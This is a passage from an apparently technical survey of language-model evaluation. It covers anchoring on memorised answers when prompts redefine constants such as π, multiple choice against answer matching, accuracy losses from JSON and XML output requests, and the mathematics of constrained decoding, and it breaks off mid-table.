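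Even so, some of the increase may not come from models returning to memorised answers in the usual sense. With no redefinition, Llama 405B answered 11 of the 15 hardest questions correctly in free text. After the swaps, it chose the ordinary answer on 14 of them when it had options, so at least three of those were answers it hadn't produced in free text. The options probably helped it find the ordinary answer, as they would on any test, but here that answer was wrong. Cohere's Command Light is an extreme case. It got none of the hardest questions right in free text without a redefinition, but it picked the ordinary answer on 6 of the 15 when the constants had unrealistic numbers and it had options.

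The two formats also differed in how much working they allowed. With the free-text prompt, the model had to end with its final answer, so it could calculate first. With the multiple-choice prompt, it had to give only the letter. The multiple-choice format was therefore a short-answer format as well as a forced choice, and the loss of working could have caused much of the increase. This would fit the pattern in the table, since a model needs working to find the surface area of the Earth but needs hardly any to give a first digit.

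Stringli and colleagues attribute the increase to the displayed answer, which they argue triggers the model's memory. That is plausible, but testing it would require one version that leaves the ordinary answer out of the options and another that lets the model write out its working before choosing a letter.

It is also unclear whether answering with the Earth's true area should count as a mistake. Giving the symbol π a new value doesn't change the size of the Earth, so a sensible person might still answer 510 million square kilometres. This objection applies to both formats, but seeing the true area in a list of options could make that answer more tempting.

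### Examples, reasoning and refusals

Stringli and colleagues also varied the prompt. On the hardest swapped questions, half the models anchored least often when the prompt included solved examples with redefined values. A single solved example had also helped PaLM on the original Redefine task. Asking the model to think step by step didn't reliably reduce anchoring on constants, though it seemed to help the more capable models on units. In the multiple-choice version, the researchers still asked for only the letter, so some models may not have reasoned.

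The gap between a model's best and worst prompt averaged 16 points, or two to three questions out of 15. Extended thinking made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in either format.

Models that did well without a redefinition tended to anchor more on the hardest swapped questions (the correlation was 0.67 in free text and 0.75 when options were shown). Part of this is inevitable, because a model can't return to an answer it doesn't know. But the same models tended to anchor less on many of the easier questions, so knowing the usual answer doesn't by itself make a model ignore the prompt.

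Some models refused to redefine anything. The table shows what share of the completely wrong answers (neither correct nor anchored) were refusals:

| Model | Refusals, free text | Refusals, options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 56% | 40% |
| Llama 70B | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 405B | 1% | 0% |

Larger models refused less often, which the researchers describe as false confidence. Solved examples almost eliminated refusals in the Llama family. Visible options reduced refusals in most of the models that refused, but they made Mistral 7B refuse more often and Llama 8B leave more answers blank. The percentages are rough because some models gave very few completely wrong answers.

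A refusal isn't always a failure. Stringli and colleagues point out that someone might redefine a constant in order to mislead the model, in which case refusing is the safer response. A list of four numbers gives the model no approved way to do this. (The section on confidence looks at what happens when the list includes one.)

### Why accuracy and anchoring can rise together

The memorised answer to an ordinary question is usually correct, so anything that helps a model recognise it will raise accuracy. The same help counts as anchoring on a conflict question, where the memorised answer is a distractor.

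Accuracy and anchoring can even rise on the same set of questions. Options remove most of the replies that are neither correct nor memorised, and those replies have to go somewhere. Here is an invented example with 100 conflict questions:

| Format | Instructed answer | Memorised answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Options, others divided in proportion | 57 | 43 | 0 |
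| Options, others mostly to the familiar answer | 45 | 55 | 0 |

In the second row, accuracy rises by 17 points and the anchoring rate by 13. But the model's preference between the two answers hasn't changed, since the memorised answer makes up 43% of their total in both formats. In the third row, that share rises to 55%, so the format has shifted the model towards the memorised answer. Accuracy still rises by 5 points, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the options had helped the model follow the prompt.

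The formula from Fei and colleagues suggests why this might affect strong models most. When a prompt redefines a constant, the memorised answer would be a wrong option whose appeal grows with ability, because better models know it better. The instructed answer's appeal should grow with ability too, and which grows faster will depend on the question. On the hardest swapped questions, the memorised answer's appeal seems to have grown faster, at least for Llama.

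Models can still rely on memory when the options are removed. When Ran and colleagues had models compute their answers, even strong ones often used a standard method where it didn't apply, sometimes despite an instruction in the prompt not to use it. They were relying on a memorised method, though not necessarily a memorised answer.

### Answer matching

Evaluators usually use multiple choice because a program can score it. Chandak and colleagues argue that this is no longer a good enough reason. In their alternative, answer matching, the model receives only the question and replies in free text. A second language model then judges whether the reply means the same thing as a reference answer.

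They tested this on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check free-text answers exactly. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Scoring method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
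| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model was right with options but wrong without them. The option-by-option test gave an average accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two tests' results often differed on which questions the model had got right.

People graded 800 free-text replies to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent language models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Unlike in the news test, some model rankings changed under answer matching. For example, Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while several GPT models rose. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter replies when they had no options to consider.

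Answer matching needs questions with a single correct answer, which many existing tests don't have. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could be wrongly marked correct by giving vague replies or several answers at once. They recommend reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a suspiciously high matching score stands out.

For conflict questions, the matcher needs two reference answers, one instructed and one memorised. Stringli and colleagues used this method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the matcher. But a matcher has also memorised answers, and it might favour the familiar one, as GPT-4o did with the toothache advice. This is less likely with numbers than with medical advice, since 1,386 and 9.42 are hard to confuse.

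## What a request for JSON or XML does to accuracy

A program can read a JSON field as easily as a multiple-choice letter, and the field can hold any answer instead of one from a list. XML, which puts each field between named tags, has the same advantages. But accuracy often falls when a prompt asks for either format, by a few points in some tests and by almost half in others, even though the model can write the same reasoning and answer inside the fields. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss comes from the format and how much from the way they tested it.

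### The first comparisons

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, at four levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the models answered in ordinary text. At the other three, they answered in text and then converted the reply, followed a written request for JSON, XML or YAML, or ran in JSON mode. The researchers tried nine prompts per format to account for the effects of wording.

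Scores on reasoning tasks mostly fell as the format restrictions tightened. The tasks were GSM8K arithmetic, keeping track of objects that people swap, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Scores barely fell when the model answered in ordinary text first and the finished answer was then converted to the required format.

On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode did about as well as text or better. It made Gemini 1.5 Flash much more accurate on a test that asks for one of 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode reduces errors in classification by narrowing the possible answers.

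How much the prompt specified also mattered. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent:

| Model | Text | "Reply in JSON" | JSON with named fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 87 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76 | 75 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 65 | 49 |

Only Llama lost much accuracy when the prompt asked for the format without naming the fields. The large drops came when the prompt also named the fields. About 60% of Claude's JSON replies on this test failed to parse, so its drop is probably not a failure of arithmetic. Parsing failures don't explain every drop, though, because nearly all of Llama's JSON replies on Last Letter parsed and it still scored 38 points lower than in text.

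### Unequal prompts and scoring

The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, published a rebuttal to the paper in November 2024. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts weren't comparable. The text prompt explained how to format the answer, while one JSON-mode prompt just said "You must use the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields.

Kurt also questioned the scoring. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to find the answer in each reply. Kurt compared this with two searches for fixed patterns, one strict and one looser, on the same set of Llama's text replies to Last Letter. Measured accuracy was 35% with the strict search, 57% with Claude and 61% with the looser search, so a difference of 20 points between formats could easily come from the scoring method.

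Kurt reran Last Letter on Llama with a better JSON prompt. The model got 66% right in text, 73% with JSON requested, and 77% with JSON also enforced. Kurt concluded that structured output improves performance, but the JSON prompt had new instructions and a new worked example, which may account for its lead over text. The comparison between 73% and 77% is fairer, but it measures only the effect of enforcement, and the gap is about six questions out of 150.

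### Why field order matters

Tam and colleagues themselves found the likely cause of one of their worst results. On Last Letter, every reply that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Here are both orders for the names Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen:

`{"answer": "NRDN", "reason": "The last letters are N, R, D and N."}`

`{"reason": "The last letters are N, R, D and N.", "answer": "NRDN"}`

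With the answer first, the reason comes too late to help, as in the JSON replies about π. If x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reason, the probability of the whole reply is

p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

When the answer field comes before the reason field, the probability of answer y and reason r given prompt x is p(y | x) p(r | x, y). Summing over every reason the model might give leaves p(y | x), because the terms p(r | x, y) sum to 1. The reason therefore has no effect on how likely the answer is to be correct. When the reason comes first, the answer depends on it, and the averaging formula from the section on short answers applies.

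Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested GPT-4o on 100 of the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics. The model got 56% right with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 17% with a JSON object that held only the answer, and 59% when the JSON also had a reasoning field.

The other three models lost little or no accuracy with answer-only JSON. They may have written out their reasoning before the JSON anyway, since nothing prevented it. GPT-4o-mini still got 54%, but only 10% when Fan forced it to reply with nothing except the inputs to a software function, which left little room for reasoning.

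Other layouts can cause the same problem. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that a structured reasoning prompt stopped helping when the model had to state its conclusion first.

The order of the reasoning and the answer in the output matters only because most models write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead fill in many positions over several rounds, so they can finalise the answer before finishing the reasoning above it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that delaying the answer gave higher accuracy than delaying positions in the reasoning in all three models tested.

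### Separating the request from enforcement

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested ten models on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, using JSON, XML and the markup languages Markdown and LaTeX. They define the format tax as accuracy in free text minus accuracy in the required format. Field order can't explain the losses they found, because the layouts they show all put the reasoning before the answer.

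The table shows each model's free-text accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points when the prompt requested a format that the decoder didn't enforce. The figures are averages over the three tests and four formats, with extended thinking off. The first six models have public weights, and the last four are available only through their companies' services.

| Model | Free text | Change after the request |
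|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 |

To separate the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues gave the six open models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. The prompt described the format and included examples. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6, so the request accounted for about 70% of the loss.

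They also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format for statistical significance. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 already showed it with the request alone, and only three showed it solely under enforcement. This makes enforcement look even less important than the averages do, partly because a smaller effect is harder to detect. (The next section looks at what enforcement does to the probabilities.)

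Scoring could have distorted these results too. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues first measured an average loss of 10.1 points, using a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the key. The loss fell to 6.6 points when a language model judged whether the answers were mathematically equivalent. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from correct answers that the program couldn't read or match, such as "10%" where the key had "10". This supports Kurt's complaint about parsing, but most of the loss remained under the second scoring method.

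Requests for a format also made writing worse. When Qwen3-32B had to write essays and similar pieces in LaTeX, its score from another language model fell by 6.8 points. To check whether the markup itself had lowered the score, the researchers removed it and had the text graded again, but the score did not improve.

### Reply length and changed answers

Average accuracy can change little even when many answers change. When given a format request, the open models wrongly answered 24% of the questions they had got right in free text. Free-text accuracy was about 61%, so roughly 15 questions in every 100 went from right to wrong. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so around 11 must have gone from wrong to right. Much of this change is probably due to chance, because Lee and colleagues sampled one reply per question at temperature 1, and even two free-text replies to the same question would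 sometimes disagree.

The changes were related to reply length. Across about 110,000 pairs of replies, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-text ones, and the median structured reply was 162 tokens shorter. Correct answers were least likely to turn wrong when the two replies were about the same length. When the structured reply was much shorter or much longer, over 40% of correct answers turned wrong. The pattern was the same with and without enforcement.

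Lee and colleagues infer that the request compresses or redirects the model's reasoning. This is plausible, but question difficulty could also explain the relationship with length. Hard questions tend to produce replies that vary in length and answers that vary from one attempt to the next, so the largest length differences may just occur on the hardest questions.

### Recovery through a second pass or extended thinking

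If models struggle because they have to reason and format at once, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the two-pass version, the model answered in free text without knowing about the format, then converted its answer when given a second request. In the other version, the prompt asked for the format, but the model could use extended thinking before answering.

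The second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. In some cases accuracy rose above the free-text score, for example by 7 points for Qwen3-8B on GPQA. Reformatting alone can't correct a wrong answer, so the model must sometimes have produced a new answer, or the scorer must have missed some answers in the original text.

Thinking raised accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11. Some of that improvement is unrelated to format, because thinking also raised Qwen3-32B's free-text score on MATH-500 from 84% to 94%. It's fairer to compare formatted and free-text replies with thinking on for both, and Qwen3-32B's average loss then shrank from 6 or 7 points on each test to at most 1. The format request hardly affected the thinking itself. In every model, no more than 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned format.

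On writing, a second pass recovered most of the lost quality for Qwen3-32B, but thinking didn't help and sometimes widened the gap.

### Newer closed models and longer schemas

GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost almost no accuracy when asked for a structured format, and GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues examined 100 of the puzzles it got right only in a structured format. Most of its free-text answers to these were wrong because of real reasoning errors, which the template seems to have helped it avoid. The companies don't publish enough about their training to show why these models keep their accuracy.

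Fan disputes that such models are immune. He used a far more demanding JSON layout, with 1,774 characters of instructions and separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. As a control, a prose prompt asked for the same things without any required format. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 100 hard mathematics problems:

| Model | Brief prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
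|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89 | 81 | 53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 54 | 34 |

Different length limits mostly explain why Fan found a 36-point fall for Haiku while Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit that limit. At 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 84%. GPT-4o-mini's fall is harder to explain this way, since none of its replies hit the limit and raising it barely helped.

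Sonnet's result did not hold when Fan later repeated a test with the same long JSON layout. The model scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other formats stayed the same. He attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service. Even if he is right, the format still affects people using the model, and that effect can appear or disappear with an update.

He also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems. JSON lowered its accuracy from 96% to 91%, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. With extended thinking, the gap was about 2 points.

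### The analysis that found almost no effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, report that structured output had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They used eight sets of questions, on subjects from arithmetic to computer networks, and asked for JSON, XML, YAML or plain text. They also varied the role assigned in the prompt, such as teacher, chef or detective.

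For each role, they counted the questions the model got right only in the first format and those it got right only in the second. If format makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. They then combined the results across roles and treated format as a cause only when the imbalance was statistically significant.

The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of question set and format, each counted twice, once at the usual 5% significance threshold and once at 10%. Two pairs showed an effect at 5%, and a third did at 10%. One of the three effects was an improvement, with YAML raising GPT-4o's accuracy on Last Letter from 94% to 98%. Among 24 tests, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

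However, many of the tests could not detect a loss like the 3.9 percentage points in *The Format Tax* because they were too small or too easy. One set had only 40 questions, so a change from 25% to 33% with JSON counted as no effect. GPT-4o already got 94% to 99% right in plain text on the arithmetic, Last Letter and object-tracking tests. The best evidence for no effect comes from two sets of 1,782 yes-or-no questions about credit decisions, where requesting JSON changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

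Some other models were more sensitive. With JSON, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on object tracking, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was perfect or nearly perfect in every format. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84% to 60% on GSM8K, even when only its valid JSON answers were counted. The disagreement with Lee and colleagues is therefore smaller than it appears from the headline figures. GPT-4o seems to lose little accuracy on fairly easy questions, but this is weak evidence about smaller models or harder questions.

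### Extracting information from text

Many programs use structured output to pull facts out of a text, which needs less reasoning than mathematics. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on seven benchmarks covering two such tasks. One is finding the names of people, places and organisations, and the other is filling in slots, such as the destination and date in a request for a train ticket. The models answered in JSON, XML or a simple list of names and values.

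They measured F1, which combines precision P (the share of extracted items that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct items that the model extracts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The choice of format changed F1 by between 2 and 46 points on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the model and the benchmark. Two models could therefore rank differently in JSON than in XML. Lepagnol and colleagues suggest trying the formats on a small sample, then choosing the best one for each model and task.

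The comparison is only between structured formats, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose relative to free text. Some of the largest differences may also come from replies that didn't parse.

### Three explanations for the loss

The simplest explanation is that the model writes less reasoning. This clearly accounts for the cases where the answer comes first or the format has no reasoning field, and it fits the recovery with extended thinking. It explains GPT-4o-mini's results less well. With Fan's long JSON layout, the model wrote more tokens than in free text (a median of 852 against 752) and scored 26 points lower. In JSON mode without that layout, it wrote only 436 tokens and lost 9 points. Some of the extra text was presumably field names and repetition, so a longer reply doesn't always contain more reasoning. Worse prose in LaTeX is also hard to explain by missing reasoning,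 especially since thinking didn't fix it.

Fan prefers a different explanation, that formatting competes with reasoning. A model writing JSON has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and field order while it solves the problem. As he made the layout more complicated, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 58% to 47% and then to 36%. When he told the model to reason first and format afterwards, it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

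But a longer layout adds more than bookkeeping, because it also breaks the solution into pieces and asks for material that the model might not otherwise write. Fan read 81 problems that models solved in free text but not in the long JSON layout. The model had skipped part of the reasoning in 37% of them and made arithmetic errors in another 27%. Competition for capacity could cause either, but so could an awkward template. Saying that a model has spare capacity also risks being circular. Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate in free text, and the main sign that Sonnet had more to spare was that JSON didn't hurt it. However, Fan also reports that Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens on problems where Haiku used 665, which is separate evidence of spare capacity.

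A format may also lead the model towards the kind of text that usually appears in it. JSON on the web is mostly data, with short values and little algebra, so a request for JSON might make a model write tersely, which could be why its reasoning gets shorter. This would also explain why no format is consistently best, since models differ in their training, and why models trained more on structured output might lose less accuracy.

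The output format changed how Nemotron solved logic puzzles. In free text, it tended to start with a table and fill it in before working through the clues, which locked in early mistakes. JSON made it reason in sequence, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points. Still, none of these studies examined the training text or looked inside the networks, so this explanation has the least direct support.

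### What the losses say about memorised answers

None of these benchmarks measures the anchoring rate, and lower accuracy on most of them is poor evidence that a model is returning to memorised answers. Last Letter and object tracking use arbitrary names and swaps, so there is usually no memorised answer to return to. In GSM8K and MATH-500, any memorised answer is probably the right one.

In one of their tests of conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory, Paraselli and colleagues asked for a JSON reply with the reasoning and the final answer in separate fields. In one example, a passage linked Nintendo with kitchen appliances, where the model's memory would suggest video games. Every prompt in this set-up appears to have asked for JSON, so the results can't show whether the models would have relied on memory less in free text.

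The three explanations predict different results for questions that redefine π. If JSON mainly shortens the model's reasoning, anchoring should rise when the question asks for the Earth's surface area, which takes several steps to calculate, and hardly at all when it asks for the first digit of π. If formatting competes with reasoning, we would expect more arithmetic errors and more memorised answers. If JSON leads the model towards familiar kinds of data, anchoring could rise or fall even on the first-digit question.

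## What blocking invalid tokens does to the answer

A model may not follow a request for JSON, but constrained decoding enforces the format by blocking invalid tokens. Lee and colleagues attributed only a small part of the accuracy loss in their tests to this blocking, but other results vary widely. On GSM8K arithmetic, enforcing JSON lowered one model's accuracy by 25 points in one test and raised that of a similarly sized model from 0% to 87% in another. The results differ partly because of how blocking changes probabilities and partly because of what each study compared.

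### The algorithm

To enforce a format, the decoder needs a grammar, which is a set of rules defining the valid outputs, and a parser, which tracks how far the output has got through those rules. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives an early description of the method, and Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the steps that it adds to the usual loop before the decoder picks each token:

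1. The parser takes the output so far and lists the tokens that could come next in a valid output.
2. The decoder sets the probability of every token that isn't on the list to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

If p(s) is the model's own probability for token s at some point in the reply, the probability after blocking is

q(s) = p(s) / Z if s is allowed, and 0 if it isn't.

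Z is the sum of p over all the allowed tokens, so it measures how well the format fits what the model was likely to write next. When Z is 0.99, blocking changes almost nothing. When Z is 0.03, the model put 97% of its probability on blocked tokens, and the decoder has to choose among the tokens that share the remaining 3%.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second case with a model that would have described something as a "great" or "huge" success. The grammar allows neither word, but it does allow "real" and "major", which both have low probabilities. Greedy decoding picks "real" because it is slightly more probable. The model then writes "real disaster", which contains only valid tokens but means the opposite of the right answer, "major success".

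### A worked example

Suppose a prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its value, and the schema accepts only whole numbers. The model writes one digit at a time. It has a 60% chance of starting with 3, the first digit of the memorised value, and a 40% chance of starting with 4, the first digit of the prompt's value (all the numbers are invented).

After a 3, the model puts 90% of the probability on a decimal point, because it is reciting 3.14159. The schema forbids decimal points, so only the remaining 10% leads to a valid reply, 3. After a 4, the model completes 462 and stops 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it adds something the schema forbids, such as a comment.

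| Method | 3 (memorised) | 462 (instructed) | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Discard invalid replies | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Block invalid tokens | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Without enforcement, the probability of a valid reply is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the memorised answer and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the instructed one. Discarding invalid replies keeps this ratio, so 462 remains six times as likely. Blocking invalid tokens changes the ratio, because 3 and 4 are both valid first digits and the decoder leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. By the time it blocks the decimal point, the 3 is already in the reply, and the only option left is to end the reply there.

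The instructed answer still gains 4 points compared with no enforcement, so accuracy rises if the scorer counts invalid replies as wrong. Whether the anchoring rate also rises depends on how the scorer classifies those replies. If it counts them all as other errors, enforcement raises the rate from 6% to 60%. If it counts 3.14159 as the memorised answer in a forbidden form, the rate is 60% with or without enforcement.

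A program that checked each reply and asked again after a failure would end up with 462 in 86% of cases, after an average of 2.4 attempts. With blocking, it would get a valid reply on the first attempt, but usually a wrong one.

Blocking doesn't always favour the memorised answer. If the schema required a decimal point, the memorised answer might be valid 90% of the time and the instructed one 10%. Discarding invalid replies would then leave the memorised answer in 93% of the remaining replies, while blocking would still produce it in 60%. Blocking doesn't account for how likely each start is to lead to a valid reply, and this can help either answer.

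The answer also depends on the decoder. Greedy decoding with blocking would give 3 every time. Beam search, which develops several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable, would choose 462 if it ranked them by the model's original probabilities (0.36 against 0.06). It would choose 3 if it ranked them by the rescaled probabilities (0.60 against 0.40).

### Sampling from the valid replies only

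The second row of the table is what a faithful sampler would produce. It gives each valid reply y to a prompt x the probability

p(y | x, valid) = p(y | x) / Σ p(y′ | x)

where the sum runs over all valid replies y′. Park, Wang and colleagues called this goal grammar-aligned decoding in a 2024 paper of that name. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, adapt an example from it that shows how far blocking can stray. A model writes five binary digits at random, and the grammar accepts 00000 or any string that starts with 1. That makes 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With blocking, the model starts with 0 half the time and then has to continue with zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

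The fix is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). In the π example, it is 0.1 after a 3 and 0.9 after a 4, and multiplying by these restores the 14% and 86%. Real outputs have far too many possible continuations to add up, so researchers have to estimate this chance.

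Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, records each invalid beginning it finds and removes that beginning's probability from later attempts. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to discover every error separately, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also records failures but discards whole invalid samples instead of blocking tokens, which makes its results exact.

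Özgü and colleagues estimate the chance of a valid ending with a small statistical model. They generate 1,000 unconstrained replies, note which are valid, and train the model to predict validity from the parser's state and the candidate token. They tested this correction on Mistral-7B with 14 grammars for logical formulas, measuring distance from the faithful distribution by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Plain blocking's distance ranged from a negligible 0.006 to 0.522. The correction cut the average distance by a factor of four to five and ran at about the same speed as blocking. ASAp, limited to 100 samples per grammar, took over five times as long and was further off than plain blocking on 11 of the 14 grammars. The correction did less well on database queries, where plain blocking was closest on one of the four.

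These tests measure how faithfully a sampler follows the model's own distribution, not how accurate its answers are. If the model favours a memorised answer and usually writes it in a valid form, a faithful sampler will return it.

Tuccio and colleagues instead trained small Llama models to give higher probabilities to valid outputs that also preserved the information in the input, without showing them any correct answers. Scores on three tasks, including labelling the names in a text, rose by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding with blocking. Some of that gain may come from practice on the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much harm blocking had done.

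### The proof that blocking can't lower accuracy

The π example shows blocking producing mostly wrong answers, yet accuracy went up. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this is no accident. Let y* be the correct answer, x the prompt and r the reasoning that the model has already written. At each token of y*, let Z be the total probability of the allowed tokens, as before. Then the probability of the correct answer with blocking is

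q(y* | x, r) = p(y* | x, r) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z can be greater than 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. In the example, Z is 1 for the first digit, and the later steps multiply to 0.9. The instructed answer therefore goes from 36% to 0.36 / 0.9 = 40%.

The proof makes several assumptions. The prompt and the reasoning must be the same with and without blocking, so the theorem doesn't apply to comparisons between enforced JSON and free text. The format must allow the correct answer. A schema that limited π to numbers below 10 would rule out 462 and reduce accuracy to zero. The scorer must also count a reply that breaks the format as wrong, even if a person could easily find the right answer in it.

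The same formula applies to every valid answer, including wrong ones. The memorised answer goes from 6% to 0.06 / 0.1 = 60%. So if the format allows both the instructed answer and the memorised one, blocking can't lower the probability of either. Both can gain probability only from invalid replies, and the theorem doesn't determine which gains more, so a guarantee about accuracy doesn't rule out anchoring.

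Under greedy decoding, blocking invalid tokens does not change a reply that would have been valid without it. Each token in that reply was the most probable one available, so it is still the most probable after the decoder removes some of the others. Reports that blocking harms answers can therefore be checked, because any loss on replies that were already valid must come from something other than blocking alone.

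### Matched prompts on eleven models

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theorem on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten of the models solved problems, and the eleventh extracted answers from other models' text. The problems came from GSM8K, the AIME competition, Last Letter, and a harder version of Last Letter with eight names instead of four. As before, these tasks measure accuracy, not anchoring.

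With the same prompt and expected format, blocking invalid tokens matched or improved accuracy in every comparison. The table shows some of the GSM8K results in per cent, for JSON with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The third column of figures is accuracy divided by the share of replies the scorer could read.

| Model | Readable when requested | Accuracy when requested | Accuracy among readable replies | Accuracy when enforced |
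|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 58.7 | 42.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 56.7 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.4 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 77.1 |

The last two columns are nearly identical. Enforcement made the unreadable replies readable, and these were right about as often as the others. Enforcement doesn't seem to have helped or hurt the arithmetic.

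Nguyen and colleagues counted many replies as unreadable only because some models put their JSON inside a Markdown code block, as they would in a chat. Just 0.2% of Gemma2-9B's replies passed without enforcement, so its accuracy was 0%, and enforcement raised it to 87%. The gain might have been much smaller if the scorer had removed the code-block markers first.

The researchers defend the strict rule because the theorem depends on it. If evaluators accept code blocks, the schema has to allow them too. Otherwise the decoder blocks replies that would have counted as correct, and the guarantee no longer holds.

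Enforcement also can't make up for a bad layout. On the four-name Last Letter task, Llama3-8B got 2% right when the decoder enforced JSON from the first token, and 71% when the model reasoned in free text and the decoder enforced the format only on the final answer.

Some of the largest gains came from restricting the answer's content as well as its form. For Last Letter, the schema required exactly four letters. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", which the restriction changed to "oyaa". Enforcing the format of the final answer added nothing to Llama3-8B's score of 54%, while requiring four letters raised it to 71%. This gives the decoder information about the correct answer, so it would also affect a conflict question. For example, a schema that required a value between 400 and 500 would rule out the memorised value of π.

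A smaller experiment prompted four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the decoder to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When the decoder contradicted the prompt by blocking both words and allowing only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits from enforcement. Geng and colleagues report gains of up to 4% on several tasks, including GSM8K. In *Lot Machine* (2026), which extracts data from auction catalogues, most models improved slightly, though one scored 0.69 with enforcement and 0.71 without. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) removed code-block markers before scoring the unenforced replies, and the enforced replies still scored higher, so lenient scoring doesn't remove the whole benefit, at least when the task is to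 fill in a given schema. A grammar built from the exact schema also beat one that only required valid JSON.

### A 25-point loss in one model

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, where the chapter on the subject has the title "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". It reports accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions, averaged over five runs with extended thinking off:

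| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
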